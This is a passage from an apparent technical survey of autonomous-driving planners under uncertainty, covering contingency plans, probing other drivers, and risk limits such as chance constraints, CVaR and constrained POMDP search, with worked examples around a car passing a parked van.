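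Observations make the tree grow quickly. The 6,561 action sequences in the driving planner of Jin and colleagues cover only one imagined future. If each action could lead to three distinguishable observations, the full tree would have (9 × 3)⁴, or 531,441, paths. Monte Carlo tree search keeps this manageable by running most of its simulations on the actions that have looked best so far. Taş, Brusius and Stiller reported in *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) that such planners were still slower than gradient-based optimisation, which improves a whole trajectory in small steps.

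### QMDP never pays to look

One way to save time is to leave the observations out. An approximation called QMDP first solves the problem as if the car could see everything, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each state. It then averages these values over the belief:

Q(b, a) ≈ Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

The first action has to suit every state the car might be in. After that, QMDP assumes that the car knows the state exactly.

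This assumption removes any reason to gather information. Suppose the car can move towards the middle of the road while it travels the first 9 metres at 9 m/s. The move adds 0.3 seconds but lets the car see behind the van immediately. The car can then choose its speed after 9 metres instead of 30, so its expected crossing time is 5.32 + 0.3 = 5.62 seconds. Without the move, the expected time is 5.88 seconds, so the move saves 0.26 seconds on average.

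QMDP assumes that the uncertainty about what is behind the van will disappear after the first second, whichever action the car takes. It therefore assigns 5.32 seconds to driving straight on and 5.62 to the move, and chooses driving straight on because its figure is lower. One second later the uncertainty remains, and the planner repeats the mistake. The approximation does less harm when useful observations arrive whatever the car does.

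In *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty*, Naghshvar, Sadek and Wiggers (2018) described an early driving planner that combined QMDP with Monte Carlo tree search. They found that the usual rule for expanding the tree gave noisy estimates of Q and made QMDP perform worse, so they changed how the search selects actions. QMDP needs a reliable value for every action in every state, because an action that looks poor in one state may be the best on average. A search that concentrates on promising actions doesn't produce reliable values for the others.

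### Contingency plans

A contingency plan has one shared first part and splits later, according to what the car then observes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review this work and express the problem as an optimisation over a set of branches. The planner minimises

Σ w_b × (cost of branch b)

where w_b is the weight of branch b, often its predicted probability. Every branch starts from the car's present state, obeys the laws of motion and stays safe in the future it represents. One more condition ties the branches together:

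u_k(b) = u_k(b′) for every step k before τ(b, b′)

Here u_k(b) is the car's acceleration and steering at step k of branch b, and τ(b, b′) is the first moment at which the car can distinguish the two futures. Without this condition, the planner could brake in the pedestrian's branch and accelerate in the other before the car could determine which applied.

Branch model predictive control (branch MPC) solves this problem with receding-horizon control, building a new tree after each step. Unlike the tree search above, it usually considers only a few futures, but it can choose any acceleration within the vehicle's limits.

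It also treats risk differently. The weights affect the cost, but in Zheng and colleagues' formulation the safety condition applies to every branch, however small its weight. A branch with a hidden pedestrian rules out passing the blocked view at 12 m/s whether its weight is 0.05 or 0.5, and C is no longer part of the calculation. The safety condition does not cover futures missing from the tree. Planners often remove branches to save time, and Zheng and colleagues warn that this can discard a critical one.

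A planner can also drop a branch once the evidence against it is strong enough, but this is safe only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Zheng and colleagues give 0.95 as an illustrative threshold for treating another driver's choice as settled. After the oncoming driver brakes once, the probability of yielding is only 0.76, so the car should keep a branch in which the driver goes first. If the driver brakes again, the probability rises to about 0.96, and the planner could drop that branch.

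### What the fork is worth

We can compare the two fixed speeds with the plan that starts at 9 m/s and speeds up if the view is clear. The expected costs below account for the 5% chance that someone is behind the van.

| Plan | Time if nobody is there | Expected cost, C = 100 | Expected cost, C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s throughout | 5.00 s | 6.00 s | 15.00 s |
| 9 m/s throughout | 6.67 s | 6.67 s | 6.67 s |
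| 9 m/s for 30 m, then 12 m/s if clear | 5.83 s | 5.88 s | 5.88 s |

The contingency plan halves the delay on a clear street, from 1.67 to 0.83 seconds, and still lets the car stop for a pedestrian. It also lowers the break-even value of C from 167 to about 88 seconds, so caution is worthwhile in more cases.

At C = 100, a planner that leaves out the fork chooses 12 m/s because it calculates that caution would add the full 1.67 seconds. A planner that includes the fork chooses to start slowly. Ignoring future observations can therefore make a car less careful in some cases and slower in others.

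### When the plan splits

The plan has to branch at the right time. Suppose the car approaches at 12 m/s, and its planner assumes that the view will open 20 metres before the place where a pedestrian might step out. The car needs 18 metres to stop, so it stops 2 metres short in the branch with a pedestrian and keeps going in the other. Both branches satisfy the safety condition, so the planner accepts 12 m/s for the part they share.

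If the view opens only 12 metres before that place, the car gets the information it needs 8 metres, or 0.67 seconds, later than planned. It then hits the pedestrian at about 8.5 m/s. Replanning does not help, because no safe action is left by the time the car detects the error. A plan that splits too early fails this way because it relies on information the car won't have in time.

A planner can also split too late. If it puts the fork beyond the end of its horizon, one sequence of inputs must suit every future, and the car passes the van at 9 m/s throughout. At the other extreme, a fork at time zero gives each future its own plan, which makes sense only if the true future is already known. QMDP is close to this extreme because it allows separate plans after a single action.

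Zheng and colleagues describe several ways to set the time from the current scene:

- Some planners split the plan when the car's best trajectories for the different futures have moved a set distance apart.
- Others wait until the predicted probability distributions differ enough for observations to separate them.
- Reachability methods calculate which positions each vehicle could get to, and find the last moment at which the car can still respond safely to every future in the tree.
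- Some recent methods optimise the time of the split together with the trajectory.

The first two methods are quick to compute but depend on thresholds that someone has to tune. The reachability method gives a deadline for the decision, but the deadline may come before the car knows enough to decide. A safe plan needs the information to arrive before the deadline.

Taş and colleagues use a forked plan when the car is unsure whether another vehicle exists. At a junction, a conventional planner must commit to crossing or waiting, and may wait only because its information is poor. Their planner weights both manoeuvres, follows a motion between the two for a short time and then continues with separate plans. It also keeps an emergency stop available, allowing for errors in measured position and speed. The researchers tested it in a real vehicle at intersections and in simulation, and report better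 interaction and comfort than with a conventional planner.

Machine-learning planners can build the same structure. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates trajectories by gradually removing random noise. The model generates up to three shared 4-second segments for all the road users together, and extends each to 8 seconds in three ways. A scoring rule then picks the trajectory with the best average score over the sampled futures.

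The nuPlan benchmark runs planners in simulated scenes taken from recorded driving and scores them from 0 to 100. In 1,118 scenes where other vehicles reacted to the car, CoPlanner scored 79.0 on its own, compared with 75.3 for an earlier diffusion planner. With an added step that refines the trajectory, CoPlanner scored 93.1 and the earlier planner scored 92.9.

A further comparison suggests that most of the benefit was in comfort. A version that used the same refinement step but judged trajectories against a single 8-second future scored 92.0 overall. CoPlanner scored better than that version on comfort (94.3 against 89.0) but slightly worse on collisions (98.3 against 98.7, where higher is better).

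Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed 4-second split won't suit every scene and that the planner doesn't account for how likely each future is. Three samples will also usually miss rare dangers. An event with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from about 97% of sets of three.

### The car that never finds a gap

A car that plans for every possible future may have no acceptable action left. If it waits until nothing another driver could do would cause a conflict, it may never join a busy road. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. It arises partly because the planner treats other people's movements as unaffected by the car, although drivers who see a car merging often make room.

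Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much each part of the interaction matters. They simulated a car joining a single lane in which one other vehicle was approaching. That vehicle's driver was cautious in half of the 600 runs and aggressive in the rest. The researchers compared these planners:

- Robust MPC prepares for the worst action the other driver could take.
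- Non-reactive branch MPC considers several futures but assumes that the other driver ignores the car.
- Reactive branch MPC also models how each type of driver responds.
- Dual MPC also counts what the car could learn from that response. The explicit version adds a bonus for gaining information, while the implicit version predicts how the car's belief will change along each branch.

No planner caused a collision, but they differed widely in how often the car merged in front of the other vehicle.

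| Planner | Merged in front | Time to finish | Average closest distance | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.0% | 5.85 s | 4.13 m | 0.047 s |
| Non-reactive branch | 4.6% | 5.22 s | 1.99 m | 0.324 s |
| Reactive branch | 24.6% | 4.93 s | 2.67 m | 0.431 s |
| Explicit dual | 47.3% | 4.62 s | 3.11 m | 0.434 s |
| Implicit dual | 43.0% | 4.65 s | 3.02 m | 1.148 s |

Adding more futures had little effect by itself. The large increases came from modelling the driver's reactions and seeking information about the driver. The dual planners also kept a greater distance than either branch planner, so they did not get their extra merges by squeezing into smaller gaps.

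Computing time is a serious obstacle. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds, and only robust MPC could keep up on the researchers' laptop. They trained a neural network to choose between robust, reactive branch and implicit dual MPC at each step. With this combination, the car merged in front in 44.8% of runs. The dual planner was used in 1.4% of steps, which cut the average computing time to 0.313 seconds. However, the slow dual planner still runs in exactly the situations where the car needs an answer quickly.

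The test was also favourable to the planners. They planned only 0.75 seconds ahead, and those that modelled the other driver's reactions used the same formula that generated them. A real driver may not fit either type.

Zheng and colleagues cite planners that run in tens of milliseconds in dense traffic with blocked views, on both simulated and physical vehicles. These planners split the optimisation into smaller problems and solve them in parallel. Faster solvers allow larger trees, but computation still grows with the number of branches, the length of the plan and the number of road users who affect one another.

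Some planners model the merge as a game in which each driver chooses the best response to the other. The game's solutions can then supply the branches of a contingency plan. This captures negotiation better than fixed forecasts do, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the results depend heavily on the cost function the planner assigns to the other driver.

### Probing and influencing other drivers

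In the simulation by Qi and colleagues, the car had to approach other drivers to tell whether they were cautious or aggressive. Watching for longer without approaching didn't help, because both types kept their cruising speed until the car came within a set distance. Then a cautious driver aimed for a speed slightly below the car's, and an aggressive driver for one slightly above it.

In one run, the implicit dual planner briefly accelerated the car after 0.6 seconds. The other driver slowed down, the planner's belief about the driver moved quickly towards "cautious", and the car merged in front. The other planners merged behind in the same situation. Engineers call an action like this brief acceleration a probe. Choosing actions both for their direct result and for what they reveal is called dual control.

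The explicit planner encourages probing with a term proportional to

b(cautious) × b(aggressive)

The product of the two types' probabilities is largest, at 0.25, when they are equally likely. It falls to 0.18 when one type has a probability of 0.76, and to 0.05 when that probability is 0.95. The planner multiplies this product by a term that rewards getting closer to the other vehicle, so the reward for approaching shrinks as the car becomes more certain of the type. According to Qi and colleagues, the explicit planner may still probe unnecessarily, while the implicit one probes only if the information would lower the expected total cost of the manoeuvre.

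Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, describe a planner that is also meant to change what the other driver does. It assigns probabilities to three intentions the driver might have (aggressive, neutral and cooperative) and to several ways of carrying out each one, such as gradual or sudden braking. It then chooses actions that should reduce this uncertainty and bring the interaction closer to a target pattern of cooperative driving. These actions must keep CVaR, the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, within a limit.

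They compared it with three earlier planners in 500 simulated lane merges and 500 crossings at a junction without signals. The first planner probes but has no risk limit, the second limits risk but doesn't probe, and the third probes and considers several predicted futures but has no limit on the worst cases.

| Planner | Merge: success | Time | Gap | Junction: success | Time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
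| Probing only | 82% | 6.80 s | 9.54 m | 78% | 8.02 s | 6.20 m |
| Risk limit only | 87% | 4.72 s | 9.84 m | 84% | 5.78 s | 6.80 m |
| Probing with several futures | 92% | 5.25 s | 8.10 m | 88% | 6.80 s | 6.10 m |
| Probing, influence and risk limit | 96% | 2.03 s | 7.60 m | 94% | 4.14 s | 5.70 m |

The new planner succeeded most often and was much faster, but it left the smallest gaps. Chakravarty and colleagues say the smaller gaps are deliberate and the CVaR limit keeps them safe. The evidence for this is limited because the simulated drivers always reacted predictably to a probe. In dense, very fast traffic, the car had little room to probe, sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and sometimes crashed.

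The planner may also have a weakness in how it combines its calculations. It computes a separate control input for each way the other driver might behave, checks the CVaR limit for each, and then applies their probability-weighted average. If one input is to brake and another is to accelerate, the average may be to hold speed, which the planner has not checked against either future. Averaging another driver's predicted positions can cause the same problem.

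### Deciding when to stop probing

A car that keeps testing another driver after it has learned enough wastes time and creates unnecessary risk. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, make the incentive to probe fade as the car learns. They describe the other driver by a single number, such as a degree of aggressiveness, and measure the car's knowledge of it by

clarity = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate)

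Clarity approaches 1 as the estimate becomes certain. The planner adds a penalty proportional to 1 − clarity, so reducing the variance helps, but by less each time. For example, reducing the variance from 1 to 1/2 raises clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, while reducing it from 1/9 to 1/10, which adds the same amount of statistical information, raises clarity only from 0.90 to 0.91. Because the gains shrink, the planner needs no separate rule for when to stop gathering information. The same variance sets a safety margin, which is wider when the car knows little about the driver.

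Wang and colleagues prove that the extra driving cost the planner incurs to learn is at most a constant times 1 − clarity, plus any error in solving the optimisation. They assume that the driver's character stays the same during the encounter and that the predicted variance never rises.

They tested this planner and four earlier ones in 500 merges and 500 junction crossings each, or 5,000 runs in all.

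| Planner | Merge: success | Collisions | Computing time | Junction: success | Collisions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 94.6% | 1.2% | 0.32 s | 93.2% | 1.4% | 0.65 s |
| D-MPPI (learns about drivers by sampling trajectories) | 92.6% | 1.4% | 0.08 s | 91.6% | 1.6% | 0.26 s |
| ID-SMPC (dual control with a safety filter) | 91.4% | 1.6% | 0.82 s | 90.4% | 1.6% | 2.12 s |
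| AIG-MPC (probing with fixed safety limits) | 86.6% | 3.0% | 1.24 s | 84.4% | 3.2% | 1.35 s |
| RA-MPPI (risk limit without probing) | 85.6% | 3.2% | 0.54 s | 82.6% | 3.8% | 0.49 s |

The advantage over the two weakest planners is clear, but the difference from D-MPPI is only one collision in 500 runs, six (1.2%) against seven (1.4%). D-MPPI also completed both manoeuvres sooner, and its computing time of 0.08 seconds in the merge was the only one shorter than the simulation's 0.1-second step.

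A second experiment of 2,880 runs removed parts of the method, and its results again raise the question of how to choose C. A version with a fixed safety margin had the fewest collisions, 0.5%, but took 7.92 seconds on average. The full method had 0.9% and took 5.63 seconds, so it saved 2.29 seconds per manoeuvre but had 0.4 percentage points more collisions. On those two figures alone, the fixed margin is better if a collision is worse than about 570 seconds of delay. The fixed margin also left about 13% of manoeuvres unfinished without a collision, compared with 6% for the full method, and the comparison would have to account for that too. A version that acted on its best estimate and ignored uncertainty was the fastest, at 5.01 seconds, but collided in 5.6% of runs.

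### Who bears the risk of a probe

A self-driving car can test whether another driver will yield by moving close enough to make that driver respond. The other driver has not agreed to the test and may have to brake suddenly, and a vehicle following closely may then hit them from behind. The car's passengers benefit from a shorter wait. A planner that minimizes the sum of everyone's risk and delay will run the test whenever doing so lowers the total, regardless of who bears the risk and who benefits.

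The objection is stronger when the car also influences the other driver. In the junction example of Chakravarty and colleagues, neither vehicle has priority. The car makes small forward movements that the other driver takes as a commitment to cross first, and the driver gives way. The car has changed the driver's choice in its own favour, as well as discovering whether the driver was willing to yield.

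Human drivers also probe, edging forward without asking permission to see whether someone will let them in. A car that freezes holds up the traffic behind it, and drivers may overtake it dangerously. These are reasons to allow some probing, but they don't determine how much risk the car may create or who should set the limit.

The safeguards in these planners limit the size of the risk but do not address whether the people exposed to it consent. Chakravarty and colleagues say that their CVaR limit keeps probes within human risk tolerance, but the designers choose the threshold in advance, and the experiments include no human drivers whose tolerance could be measured. Wang and colleagues require a wider margin around a driver the car knows little about, but their planner can violate this requirement at a penalty, so that the optimisation always has a solution. Qi and colleagues enforce a minimum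 distance between the vehicles along every branch. The Wang and Qi studies simulate only two vehicles, so their collision rates cannot include a third vehicle rear-ending a car that brakes in response to a probe.

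## Limiting the probability and severity of harm

A planner that minimises expected cost allows any level of danger if it saves enough time, so many engineers add a separate rule for rare, severe outcomes. The rule may cap the probability of a collision, evaluate each plan by its worst cases, or limit the total harm the car is expected to cause. Depending on the rule, the car may pass the same parked van at different speeds.

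### Four rules for the parked van

Let L be the car's loss in seconds, which is its travel time plus C if it hits the pedestrian. A planner could apply any of these rules:

- Expected cost: choose the plan with the smallest average loss, E[L].
- Chance constraint: choose the fastest plan for which P(collision) ≤ δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): choose the plan with the smallest average loss over the worst fraction α of cases.
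- Budget on expected cost: choose the fastest policy for which the expected number of collisions is at most ĉ, averaged over everything the policy might do.

The table uses δ = 0.001 per encounter, α = 0.05 and ĉ = 0.001, and compares only the two fixed speeds.

| Rule | Condition for passing at 12 m/s | Result when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | p × C is below 1.67 s | allowed if C is below about 167 s |
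| Chance constraint | p is at most 0.001 | never allowed, whatever C is |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 × p × C is below 1.67 s (for p up to 0.05) | allowed if C is below about 8.3 s |
| Budget on expected cost | p × share of encounters at 12 m/s is at most 0.001 | allowed in one encounter out of ten, whatever C is |

### A limit on probability

A chance constraint means designers don't have to assign a number to the harm of an injury, but it does not account for severity. At 10 m/s the car would hit the pedestrian at 4 m/s, less than half the impact speed at 12 m/s. Both count as one collision, so when p is above the limit, the constraint rules out both speeds. The car must slow to about 9.4 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop in 12 metres. If p is 0.0009, which is below the limit, the car may pass at 12 m/s even if C is a million seconds, which makes the expected loss about 900 seconds.

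A strict limit can also leave the car with no permitted action. If the pedestrian might step out 8 metres ahead, 9 m/s is too fast as well, and a car that can only choose between these two speeds has no acceptable plan. In *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, Manas and Paschke (2026) point out that making every requirement a hard limit leaves fewer feasible plans, while turning them all into penalties lets a planner trade safety for progress. Their driving planner has hard limits on speed and clearance from other road users. It treats a larger clearance and a lower speed as preferences, and drops most of them if the optimisation fails.

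The minimum clearance applies to every predicted behaviour, however unlikely, as in branch MPC. This amounts to a chance constraint with δ = 0 for those behaviours. Manas and Paschke observed no collisions in simulations of six highway and intersection scenarios.

### Judging a plan by its worst cases

At 12 m/s and p = 0.01, the worst 5% of cases contain all the collisions and four uneventful crossings for each one. Their average loss is

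0.2 × (5 + C) + 0.8 × 5 = 5 + 0.2C

At 9 m/s the loss is always 6.67 seconds, so slowing down pays once C exceeds about 8.3 seconds.

With α = 0.05, CVaR has the same effect on this choice between two speeds as multiplying C by 1/α, or 20. With α = 1, minimizing CVaR is the same as minimizing expected cost. With α = 0.01, the worst cases are all collisions, so the car slows down if a collision is counted as worse than a 1.67-second delay. Once p reaches α, increasing it further doesn't change CVaR. With α = 0.05, for example, the CVaR at 12 m/s is 5 + C whether p is 0.05 or 0.5.

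CVaR also leaves out ordinary cases. The contingency plan that starts at 9 m/s takes 5.83 seconds if the view is clear and 6.67 seconds in the 5% of cases with a pedestrian behind the van. Its CVaR is therefore 6.67 seconds, the same as for driving at 9 m/s throughout, so minimising CVaR alone would give the planner no reason to speed up. This is an argument for using CVaR as a limit and minimising average cost within it.

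An earlier method penalised risk by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the expected value. Naghshvar and colleagues tried this in a highway simulation with a stationary object ahead and a sensor range of 60 metres. Without the penalty, the car averaged 23.2 m/s and needed a safe following distance of 75.9 metres, which was beyond its sensor range. With a small penalty, it averaged 19.2 m/s and needed 53.2 metres. Variance is a crude measure of danger because it includes unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones.

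Some planners calculate the CVaR of a safety margin, such as the distance to a collision, instead of a loss. A small margin is bad, so they average its lowest values. Wang and colleagues assume that the margin follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives a formula quick enough to use during optimisation:

CVaR = μ − σ × φ(z)/α

Here z is the point below which a fraction α of a standard bell curve lies, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. For α = 0.05, the formula gives roughly μ − 2.06σ. If the mean margin is 5 metres and the standard deviation is 1 metre, the worst 5% of cases average about 2.9 metres.

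The bell curve describes small errors around one prediction well, but not the risk that a hidden pedestrian steps out. At 12 m/s, the car stops 6 metres too late if someone does. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this, and the car has a margin of 6 metres otherwise. The mean margin is then 5.88 metres and the standard deviation 1.19 metres, so the bell-curve formula gives an average of 2.7 metres for the worst 1% of cases, which looks safe. The true average is −6 metres, because all of those cases are collisions.

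A planner can have a better CVaR and still collide more often. In the lane-merging experiment by Wang and colleagues, the planner with a risk limit but no probing had the largest worst-case margin, 2.09 metres, but also collided most often. Their own planner had a smaller margin, 1.51 metres, and the fewest collisions.

### A budget met only on average

A car can meet a budget of 0.001 collisions per encounter by driving past one van in ten at 12 m/s and the rest at 9 m/s. The average collision probability is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the average crossing time falls from 6.67 to 6.5 seconds. This is the best policy the budget permits if the car has only those two speeds. Jamgochian notes that with k constraints, an optimal policy may need to mix up to k + 1 actions in the same state, balancing risky actions with safer ones. Driving slowly past nine vans does not protect a pedestrian who steps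 out from behind the one the car passes at 12 m/s.

A chance constraint has the same loophole if it applies to the policy before the car has picked a speed. To close it, designers must apply the constraint to the speed the car actually picks.

Averaging risk can be useful because slowing down causes longer delays in some places than in others. A car can take most of its allowed risk where a little risk prevents a long delay, and be stricter elsewhere. This also exposes some people to more risk than others, and whoever writes the objective has to decide whether that is acceptable.

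*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from two non-driving tasks that a planner's average cost can stay within budget while individual runs exceed it. In the first task, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. A standard planner had an average cost of 0.66 against a budget of 0.9, but 59% of its runs exceeded the budget. In the second, a robot had to work out its position before moving to a goal. Its average cost was 0.092 against a budget of 0.1, and 10% of runs went over.

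Designers who care about individual runs can limit how often the total goes over budget:

P(total cost > ĉ) < α

Jamgochian describes this form of chance constraint as an alternative to limiting the average. Both planners would have failed with α = 0.05.

### Per moment, per trip and per fleet

A limit of 0.001 means little until someone says what it covers. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, apply a limit separately to each time step but jointly to everyone nearby. Their planner combines the collision probabilities for individual pedestrians as

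P(any collision) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

The formula assumes that the pedestrians' movements are independent. Five people who each pose a risk of 0.0005 give a combined risk of about 0.0025, so the car would meet a limit of 0.001 for each person but exceed that limit for the group.

Limiting the risk at each moment does not determine the risk of the whole encounter. A car that checks ten times a second makes 50 checks in the 5 seconds it takes to pass the van. If the risk at each check is 0.1%, the total is about 4.9% when the risks are independent, but 0.1% when the same rare event causes the danger at every check.

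To guarantee a limit for the whole encounter, engineers can divide it into shares:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₅₀ ≤ δ

The probability of at least one collision is never more than the sum of the probabilities at each step, so dividing the limit among the steps works even if the risks are related. An equal split can be needlessly strict. If the limit for the encounter is 0.02 and there are 50 steps, each step gets 0.0004. The car then can't pass at 12 m/s, because the whole risk of 0.01 falls at the moment the pedestrian steps out. If the planner gives most of the allowance to that moment, the car can pass at 12 m/s and stay within the limit.

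Small risks add up over many encounters. A car that passes 100 vans on a trip, with an independent collision risk of 0.001 at each, has a 9.5% chance of at least one collision. A fleet that passes a million vans a day at that risk would have about 1,000 collisions a day. To keep the fleet to an average of one collision a year, the limit per encounter would have to be about 2.7 in a billion. A fixed annual limit for the fleet becomes stricter for each car as the fleet grows, while a fixed limit per encounter allows collisions to increase with the number of cars.

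A limit on a whole trip only works if the planner remembers how much risk the car has already taken. Otherwise it starts with a full budget each time it replans, and a limit per trip turns into a limit per moment. Jamgochian updates the budget after each action:

new budget = (old budget − expected cost of the action) / γ

If the remaining budget comes out negative, the planner sets it to zero. With γ = 1 and a trip budget of 0.001, a manoeuvre with an expected cost of 0.0004 leaves 0.0006, even if nothing goes wrong. Taking risks early in the trip therefore makes the car more cautious later, and once the budget is zero, the car can choose only plans that its model predicts will cause no harm.

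A discount factor γ that makes sense for travel time can weaken a safety limit. When γ is below 1, the unspent budget grows because future harm counts for less. Several of the tests use γ = 0.95. In a car that replanned ten times a second, that value would give a collision 5 seconds ahead only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its full weight, so the planner could accept 13 times the probability of that collision.

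### Searching for a plan within the budget

A constrained POMDP adds a cost function and a budget to the POMDP. If V_R is the expected total reward of a policy and V_C its expected total cost, the planner must maximise V_R while keeping V_C ≤ ĉ. Jamgochian's planners combine the two in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

V_R − λ × (V_C − ĉ)

The multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost and can't be negative. In the van example, it is a number of seconds per collision, so it has the same role as C. Designers do not have to choose it, because the search adjusts it by a method called dual ascent:

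1. Start with a guess for λ.
2. Simulate a possible future from the current belief. At each point, favour the action with the highest Q_R − λQ_C, where Q_R and Q_C are its estimated reward and cost, and add a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried.
3. Compare the estimated cost at the start of the tree with the budget. Raise λ if the cost is too high and lower it if there is room to spare: new λ = λ + η × (Q_C − ĉ), or zero if that is negative. The step size is η.
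4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the computing time runs out, then act, and update the belief and the remaining budget.

In the van example, if the budget is 0.001, η is 10,000, λ starts at 100 and the estimates are exact, passing at 12 m/s has a penalized time of 5 + 100 × 0.01 = 6 seconds. This is less than the 6.67 seconds at 9 m/s, so the search picks 12 m/s. That choice exceeds the budget by 0.009, which raises λ by 90 to 190. The penalized time at 12 m/s is now 6.9 seconds, so the search picks 9 m/s, and λ falls by 10. After three such steps, λ is 160 and the penalized time at 12 m/s is 6.6 seconds, so the search picks 12 m/s again.

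From then on, the search picks 12 m/s once for every nine times it picks 9 m/s, so dual ascent reaches the one-in-ten policy without being given it. With smaller steps, λ would settle at about 167 seconds, the break-even value of C. A planner given a limit therefore still weighs collisions against delay, and in this case it counts a collision as equivalent to less than three minutes of delay.

Jamgochian's search updates λ after every simulated future, as does the earlier algorithm it extends, which *C-MCTS* (2023) explains. The earlier algorithm needed a short list of possible actions and observations. Jamgochian adapts it to continuous ones, such as steering angles, by adding branches gradually. After N visits, a point in the search tree can have at most kN^a branches, where k and a are settings. With k = 1 and a = 0.5, a point needs 100 visits before it can have ten branches.

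Jamgochian tested three versions of the method on the robot that must find its position, on a pursuit of a moving target, and on a simulation of storing carbon dioxide underground. With a cost budget of 0.1, the robot's average cost was between 0 and 0.09, while its average reward ranged from −6.5 to 51.9. In the storage test, all three versions had an average cost of about 0.001, slightly over the budget of zero. He acknowledges that the method is guaranteed to meet its constraints only as the search continues indefinitely, so a planner that has to stop early may choose an unsafe action.

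Using one λ for the whole tree causes another problem. In one example, a robot must move towards a light to see where it is, without overshooting into a forbidden area. A step of 5 should have had no expected cost, because the robot could still correct its course afterwards. But the search estimated a cost of 0.32, more than three times the budget, because its estimate included unsafe moves it had tried after that step.

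Stocco and colleagues address this by giving each point in the tree its own λ. In the robot test, the share of runs that exceeded the budget fell from 10% to 2%, with a similar average reward. In the tiger test, it fell from 59% to 27%, but the average reward also dropped, from −4.8 to −16.2. There was no improvement in the carbon-storage test, where eight or nine of the ten runs exceeded the budget of zero with either method.

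### Planning in whole manoeuvres

A car can shorten the search by choosing among manoeuvres, such as "pass the van at 9 m/s", instead of individual control inputs. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm for this, Constrained Options Belief Tree Search (COBeTS). Each manoeuvre, or option, has conditions for starting, a controller that carries it out and a rule for ending. The search simulates each option to its end before choosing the next.

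The tree shrinks quickly as manoeuvres get longer. Nine actions with three possible observations each gave 531,441 paths over four steps. If the car has nine manoeuvres that each last two steps and lead to three distinguishable results, there are 27², or 729, paths over the same four steps.

COBeTS also passes the remaining budget to each manoeuvre. Jamgochian and colleagues prove that the whole plan stays within its budget, however short the search, if the amount passed on is never negative and every manoeuvre the planner considers keeps its expected cost within that amount. A short search may still produce a slow plan.

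Even with the proof, whoever designs the manoeuvres still has the hardest work to do. The formal definition of a manoeuvre's cost includes the expected cost of everything that follows it. A manoeuvre that ends with the car at 12 m/s just before a blind spot fails the condition, even if nothing has gone wrong so far, because no safe continuation exists. The guarantee also limits only the expected cost, so a plan can satisfy it and still exceed the budget in some runs.

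In his dissertation, Jamgochian compares COBeTS with two of his earlier planners, which search over individual actions. The tests add two tasks in which a robot vacuum cleaner must find its position and reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. One robot can only detect when it bumps into a wall, and the other measures distances with lidar.

| Test | Budget | COBeTS: reward | Cost | CPFT-DPW: reward | Cost | CPOMCPOW: reward | Cost |
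|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a line | 0.1 | 68.6 | 0.027 | 5.9 | 0 | −9.2 | 0.032 |
| Carbon storage | 0.000001 | 3.40 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.51 | 0.00001 |
| Vacuum cleaner, bumper | 0.1 | 5.73 | 0.038 | −4.76 | 0.036 | −3.76 | 0 |
| Vacuum cleaner, lidar | 0.1 | 5.23 | 0.020 | −4.57 | 0 | −4.55 | 0 |

COBeTS earned the highest reward in every test and kept its average cost within budget. The earlier planners could not search far enough ahead to guide the vacuum cleaners to their goal. In a separate test with the robot on a line, COBeTS used only manoeuvres that met the safety condition and stayed within budget even with few simulations. CPFT-DPW needed more simulations to do so.

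The size of the advantage is less certain. CPFT-DPW scored 51.9 on the robot task in the earlier experiments and 5.9 here, which suggests the results depend heavily on how the researchers configure each planner. They ran each vacuum-cleaner test only 50 times and the carbon storage test only ten times, too few to reveal rare failures.

None of these tests involves driving. Using COBeTS on a road would require a model of other people as well as suitable manoeuvres. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) provides such a model, a POMDP for a pedestrian near an obstruction. Its hidden variables describe whether the person exists, how they are moving and how they tend to behave, and its observations include whether a collision has happened. A constrained planner could count a collision as its cost, but its budget would be only as reliable as the model's estimate of p.

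### When the estimated probability is wrong

A limit on the probability of harm applies to the car's estimate, which may be wrong. If a poor predictor puts p at 0.001 instead of 0.01, 12 m/s meets the chance constraint, so the car drives past the van at that speed in every encounter, with ten times the permitted risk. With the same error, a car that uses CVaR with C = 1,000 still slows down, because the CVaR at 12 m/s is 25 seconds. However, a planner that used expected cost with C set 20 times higher would also slow down.

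Random error in the calculation can also let a dangerous plan through. Suppose the true risk is 0.002, twice the limit, and the planner estimates it from 1,000 simulated futures. The plan passes if no more than one of them contains a collision, and the chance of that is 41%.

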